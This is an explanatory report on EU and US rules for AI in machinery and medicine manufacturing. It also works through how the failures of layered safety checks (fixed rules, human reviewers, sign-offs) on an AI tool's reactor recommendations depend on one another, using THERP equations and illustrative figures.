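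Before the amendment, a robot with an AI safety component could have fallen under both the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery to a different part of the Act to avoid this overlap. As a result, most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to such machines, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission has to add suitable safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead.

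The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly note. It sets health and safety requirements for machines on the EU market and, according to EUROGIP, covers software, autonomous systems and AI. Under the regulation, control systems whose behaviour evolves by itself must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and range of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The limit has to be part of the machine, so a manufacturer cannot replace it with an engineer's approval of each movement.

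Manufacturers have a fixed date, but the additional AI requirements are still to come. Intertek, which sells testing services and so benefits when companies act early, argues that this is no reason to wait. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing in May before the amendment's adoption, expected that manufacturers could rely in the meantime on standards developed for the AI Act. Until those standards exist, it advised them to assess risks using current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

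### Annex 22 and medicines

The EU's strictest proposal on AI in manufacturing is *Annex 22*, a draft supplement to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, and the European Commission published it for consultation in July 2025. It covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such AI would have to give the same output whenever it receives the same input, and could not keep learning during use. Under the draft, companies should not use language models for these critical tasks.

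For the models it does allow, an expert in the process would set the test criteria in advance. These must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company would first have to measure how well its people do the job. If inspectors miss 20% of defects, a model that also misses 20% would satisfy the clause, so the clause protects patients only as well as the old process did.

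The draft also lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then document that person's responsibility and monitor their performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. Replacing some testing with human review could work poorly for rare defects, which people miss more often than common ones.

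Annex 22 is not final, and Pharmaceutical Online confirmed on 4 November that it was still a draft. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). In February, the agency still expected a final text by the end of the year, but by June its *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date.

The ban on language models may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing them, and announces a workshop on 30 June and 1 July about possible safeguards. EMA asked experts how reliably such safeguards catch false outputs, what human oversight would still be needed, and whether some decisions are too critical for language models under any combination of safeguards and oversight. A company planning to use a language model for batch release therefore doesn't yet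 know whether this will be banned or allowed with conditions.

### American employers' duties

The US regulator OSHA has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes, according to National Law Review, but employers' existing duties apply whatever software they use. The general duty clause requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, and employers cannot pass this duty to a vendor or an algorithm. If an operator is hurt because of the reactor tool's recommendation, the plant can't defend itself by saying the tool was wrong.

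Some of the more specific rules require physical protection. A camera that detects a hand near a press can supplement the required guard but not replace it. Other rules require people to do certain tasks. Before workers repair a machine, for instance, the employer needs procedures for cutting off its energy and locking it off, and people have to do the training and periodic inspections. Machines that AI controls need the same procedures.

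National Law Review also advises employers to let people, not AI, make the final decision to stop or restart work. This is a lawyer's recommendation, not a legal requirement. It suits restarting better than stopping, because the reactor must trip without waiting for anyone's approval.

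## What several layers catch together

A tier 4 change at the reactor goes through fixed rules, an engineer's review and a sign-off. If each of these misses 20% of harmful recommendations and they fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% get past all three. But the harmful recommendations that the rules and the reviewer miss are probably the hardest to recognise, so the sign-off is likely to miss more than 20% of them.

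For two checks, the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Layers of protection analysis also multiplies probabilities, which is why it counts only independent layers.

### The nuclear handbook's equations

Dependence is the degree to which one check is more likely to fail because an earlier check failed. The best-known way to quantify it comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which estimates how often people make mistakes in a nuclear power plant. Swain and Guttmann describe THERP in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final version 1983). Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, still called it the most widely used method of its kind.

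Let k be the share of errors that the second check would miss by itself. THERP gives five levels for the share that the second check misses among errors the first check missed.

| Dependence | Second check's miss rate | If k = 20% | If k = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31% | 15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

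Dependence between checks weakens good checks the most. Low dependence barely changes the miss rate of a reviewer who misses 20% of errors, but it multiplies the miss rate of one who misses 1% by six. Under high dependence, even a nearly perfect second reviewer misses about half of the errors the first one missed.

Swain and Guttmann chose the constants 20, 7 and 2 by judgement. They tried a logarithmic scale but found the resulting error probabilities unrealistically low. They also tried dividing the range into quarters, but that made the step from zero to low dependence too large. They settled on values that gave believable answers, called them interim, and advised analysts to use real data where it existed.

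### A first attempt to measure dependence

Analysts have used the same constants for over four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the constants have no empirical basis and try to estimate dependence from an experiment. Their formula, written as a fraction, is

dependence = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

where w is the number of trials in which the first action failed and m is the number in which both failed. THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5%, 14% and 50%.

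The data come from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear plant. Dependence in eight example pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But the analysis is preliminary. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and six of the eight results rest on a single trial in which both actions failed. One of the 100% figures comes from one student who failed the first action and then the second.

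The range also leaves out low values, because every pair listed had at least one joint failure and pairs without any would have come out at zero. Yang and Park assumed a k of 0.001 instead of measuring it, which is probably too low, since the students failed one of the steps in about a third of the trials. Using one third as k for that step would lower one pair's estimated dependence from 53% to about 30%. The experiment concerned one person's successive actions, while the reactor's reviewers check someone else's work. Still, the experiment shows how a plant could estimate dependence from its own records.

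### How much human checkers miss

Swain and Guttmann also estimate how often a person who checks someone else's work fails to notice an error.

| Kind of check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine, without written material | 20% |
| One-off, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on, with measurements | 1% |
| Second routine check of the same work | 50% |

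They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory studies, in which inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. For a routine check with a checklist, they consider anything from 5% to 50% plausible. The estimates assume that the checker can see the error directly, without interpreting anything. Judging whether a jacket can cool a higher feed is harder than seeing that a valve is open, so the reactor's reviewers may do worse.

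The 50% for a second check follows from high dependence, and the handbook gives no credit for a third. An experiment it cites, with staff at an electronics plant, found more benefit from repeated checks. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the second and third each found about another 15%. By the sixth, inspectors could find essentially nothing more. If the second inspection had been independent and equally good, it would have found 45% of the remaining 55%, or about 25% of the total. By Yang and Park's formula, the dependence was about 40%. The inspectors knew it was an experiment and took it as a challenge, so dependence may be higher in routine checks.

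### The reactor calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that the reactor's fixed rules stop 30 of the month's 50 harmful recommendations. Of the other 20, the software sends 15 to a reviewer and releases 5 without review. The reviewer misses 3 of the 15, or 20%. Together with the 5 released without review, 8 of the original 50 get through, or 16%.

In general, for H harmful recommendations,

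escapes = H × r × (u + (1 − u) × m)

where r is the share the rules miss, u the share of the remainder released without review, and m the share the reviewer misses. Here that is 50 × 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 8.

Multiplying the three rates gives 50 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1 escape. That count would be wrong even if the checks were independent, because the 5 released recommendations never reach the reviewer.

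The plant could add a second reviewer, who also misses 20% when working alone and who sees everything the first one approved.

| Dependence between reviewers | Missed by both | Total escapes |
|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | 3 (by the first) | 8 |
| Zero | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Low | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| High | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Complete | 3 | 8 |

The second reviewer prevents 2.4 escapes a month if the two reviewers' misses are independent, but only 1.2 if they tend to miss the same errors. Even a perfect second reviewer would leave 5 escapes a month, now the largest group, because those recommendations skip review.

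If the plant measured the first reviewer's 20% miss rate on all harmful recommendations, including obvious ones that the rules would have blocked, that rate is too low for the 15 that reach the queue. With moderate dependence between the rules and the reviewer, the reviewer would miss 31% of those 15, and 9.7 harmful recommendations would escape instead of 8.

### Where the next improvement lies

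Changing one input at a time shows what each improvement would achieve.

| Change | Escapes per month |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Rules stop 40 instead of 30 | 4 |
| Software releases 2.5 of the 20 instead of 5 | 6 |
| Reviewer misses 10% instead of 20% | 6.5 |
| Second reviewer, high dependence | 6.8 |
| Reviewer sees everything the rules pass | 4 |

The second, third and fourth rows each halve one miss rate. Halving the rules' miss rate helps most because the rules apply to every recommendation, but it requires finding ten more harmful cases that engineers can describe in advance. Each additional case the rules block prevents only 0.4 escapes on average, because the later gates would have stopped the rest. A rule that blocks one of the 5 released recommendations prevents one full escape, so audits of released recommendations are a good source of new rules.

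The cost of additional review depends on how many sound recommendations have to be checked. Suppose the software releases 600 sound recommendations a month and sends another 350 to review, and each review costs $100. Reviewing the released group as well would cost $60,500 a month and prevent 4 escapes, at about $15,000 each. A second reviewer would check roughly 335 approved recommendations and prevent 1.2 escapes under high dependence, at about $28,000 each. People often miss rare errors, and one in 121 of the released recommendations is harmful. If the reviewer missed half of the harmful ones, each prevented escape would cost about $24,000, which is still less than with the second reviewer.

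This comparison treats all escapes as equally bad. In the reactor's scheme, only tier 2 recommendations may skip review, so if the sorting works, the 5 escapes released without review might cost $1,000 each. The 3 that the reviewer misses could each spoil a batch and cost $100,000. A second reviewer would then save $120,000 a month, while reviewing the released group would save only $4,000. If one of the 5 was badly sorted and also cost $100,000, reviewing that group would save about $83,000, which would make the extra reviews worthwhile. The plant has to find out how serious the 5 are before it decides where to add reviews.

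### Shared data and shared assumptions

Checks often fail together because they use the same data. If the coolant thermometer sticks at 15 °C, the fixed rules, the simulation and the reviewer's screen all show spare cooling capacity that the reactor does not have.

Swain and Guttmann work through a similar case, in which a technician calibrates three instruments with one set of test equipment. They estimate a 1% chance that the technician sets up the equipment wrongly. If that happens, the first instrument appears to need adjustment, and the technician adjusts it. When the second also seems wrong, the technician becomes suspicious 90% of the time and finds the mistake. Otherwise, the technician misadjusts all three. The chance of this is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Three independent errors with a 1% chance each would all occur once in a million times, so sharing the equipment makes the failure a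 thousand times more likely.

Repeating the same method also repeats its errors. The handbook gives the example of a person checking their own tax return. If they add a column of figures from top to bottom again, the second check depends heavily on the first. If they add it from bottom to top, the dependence is low. If they wait a day, the second check of the arithmetic is essentially independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. The designer of the beam above the reactor likewise repeated the arithmetic with the same wrong formula.

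People who never communicate can make errors on the same cases, as can language models from different companies. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Each version was very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. The experiment used one problem and student programmers. It shows that multiplying the versions' failure rates overstates the benefit of extra versions, though they may still help.

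Two reviewers who never confer can still both miss more harmful recommendations than multiplying their miss rates predicts. Suppose half of the harmful recommendations in the queue are easy, and every reviewer catches them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 40% of those. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss 4%. They actually both miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%. Keeping the reviewers apart doesn't help with the hard half, but a different method might, such as a heat balance from a second thermometer.

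### Reading the AI's reasoning first

A reviewer who reads the tool's explanation before looking at the plant may follow its reasoning to the same mistake. Hospitals, where two nurses often check a drug dose, call this primed checking. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) describes independent checking as two people verifying separately, without sharing information that could bias the second. It reports that priming can lead to confirmation bias, so that the second person finds fewer errors. It also cites focus groups in which intensive-care nurses named ward layout, IT system limits and the routine nature of the checks among the obstacles. Patient Safety Solutions adds that double checks may never be truly independent in practice, even when policy requires it.

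Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, turns this into a mathematical theory of hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong with a machine. In the paper's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%. The engineer then reviews the AI's list and looks for hazards it missed, with four handicaps:

- The list narrows the engineer's thinking to 80% of the possible hazards.
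- Only 30% of the effort goes into looking for new ones.
- The engineer keeps only 70% of the findings that the AI did not have.
- Management allows only 60% of the usual time.

Multiplied together, these leave about 10% of the engineer's normal ability to find what the AI missed. The two together then find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

or 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

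The result depends on four numbers that, as Siddique acknowledges, nobody has measured. Multiplying them assumes that the handicaps act independently, although Siddique writes that time pressure makes the other three worse. It also assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the hazards, although people often find the most in the first hours of a search. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because with these detection rates the engineer would have to keep about two thirds of their normal ability for the combination to match the engineer alone.

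Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. It reports that this order of work is harmless once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but its own formula gives 84%. Its 88% figure for people and AI working independently assumes three engineers, while the 68% figure assumes one. With one engineer, the formula gives 84%, which is impossible because the engineer alone finds 85% and the combined list includes everything the engineer found.

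If the engineer makes a list before asking the AI for additions, the final list will be at least as long as the engineer's own unless somebody deletes entries. This conclusion is safer because it doesn't depend on the numbers above. The theory is most relevant to finding what the tool left out, such as a new raw material. It applies less directly to approving a single feed rate, where the reviewer has to judge one proposal.

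### Relying on the other checker

A first reviewer may read less carefully because a second will look too, and the second may trust the first one's approval. Swain and Guttmann consider a supervisor who has told an operator to reopen a valve. If the operator forgets, they estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor still believes the valve is open, because operators almost always carry out such instructions.

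They dismiss the worry that a check can make the people being checked so careless that it does more harm than good, and say they know of no such case. But when the reviewers' misses are highly dependent, it takes less carelessness than one might expect to cancel the benefit of a second review. The reactor's second reviewer misses 60% of what the first one missed. If the first reviewer relaxes and misses 33% instead of 20%, the two together miss 0.33 × 0.6, or about 20%, which is what the first reviewer would have missed alone without relaxing.

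A plant can make this less likely by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded one. It can also give the reviewers different tasks. For example, one could check the jacket while the other recalculates the peak temperature.

### Measuring the whole pipeline

Measuring each gate separately doesn't show how often they all miss the same error. Engineers can measure this by planting known errors before the fixed rules, instead of only in the review queue, and recording which gate, if any, catches each one. If 16 of 100 planted errors get through every gate, the true escape rate for errors of that kind is probably between 9% and 25%.

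The results can be too favourable if the engineers who wrote the rules also invent the test errors, because they will think of hazards the rules already cover. Old incidents, mistakes from other sites and errors written by outsiders make a fairer test.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate the dependence between reviewers. Suppose the first reviewer misses 29 of 144 planted errors in a year. The second misses 20% of all the planted errors, but 17 of those 29 (59%). Yang and Park's formula then gives a dependence of 48%, close to THERP's high level. Even after a year of testing, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, because the first reviewer missed only 29 errors.

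Running the same errors through a copy of the pipeline with one layer removed shows what that layer contributes. Without the fixed rules, and with the other rates unchanged, 20 of the reactor's 50 harmful recommendations would escape instead of 8. The rules stop 30 but prevent only 12 escapes, because the later layers would have caught the other 18. If the reviewer approved everything, 20 would also escape. Removing the routing step, which saves work but is not a safety layer, would reduce escapes to 4 because a person would review every recommendation the rules passed. Engineers should run these tests offline, since removing a layer from the live plant would expose it to real errors.

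In shadow operation, the pipeline processes real recommendations and records its decisions, but people run the reactor as before, without carrying out the recommendations. This tests the pipeline on the tool's actual errors at their actual frequency, which planted errors can't do. However, engineers can't observe what a recommended change would have done to the reactor, so they have to judge it afterwards or simulate it. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that nobody will act on their decisions.

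Once the pipeline is live, the plant can count the escapes that someone notices. Eight in one month are consistent with a long-run rate of about 3.5 to 16 a month, and 96 in a year with a rate of 6.5 to 9.8 a month. If a month passes without any, the true rate could still be 3 a month. These counts are far too imprecise to evaluate a second reviewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 6.8 a month, the plant would need more than six years of data before adding the reviewer and as many after.

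The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate the total number of harmful recommendations, including those both missed. If each finds 12 and an average of 9.6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 9.6 = 15. This works only if the reviewers are independent. The more their blind spots overlap, the lower the estimate and the safer the pipeline appears. Under high dependence, for example, they would have 10.8 in common, and the estimate would fall to 13.3 although the true number was still 15.

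No published study appears to have measured a complete pipeline, from fixed rules through routing and human review to sign-off. The closest is the hospital record-keeping simulation by Eminovic and colleagues, which combined fixed rules with a model checker but had no person review the entries. Studies of human reviewers, such as the Siemens experiment, measured only one gate. A manufacturer therefore cannot look up how much its gates will catch together, and multiplying their separate results will usually overestimate it.
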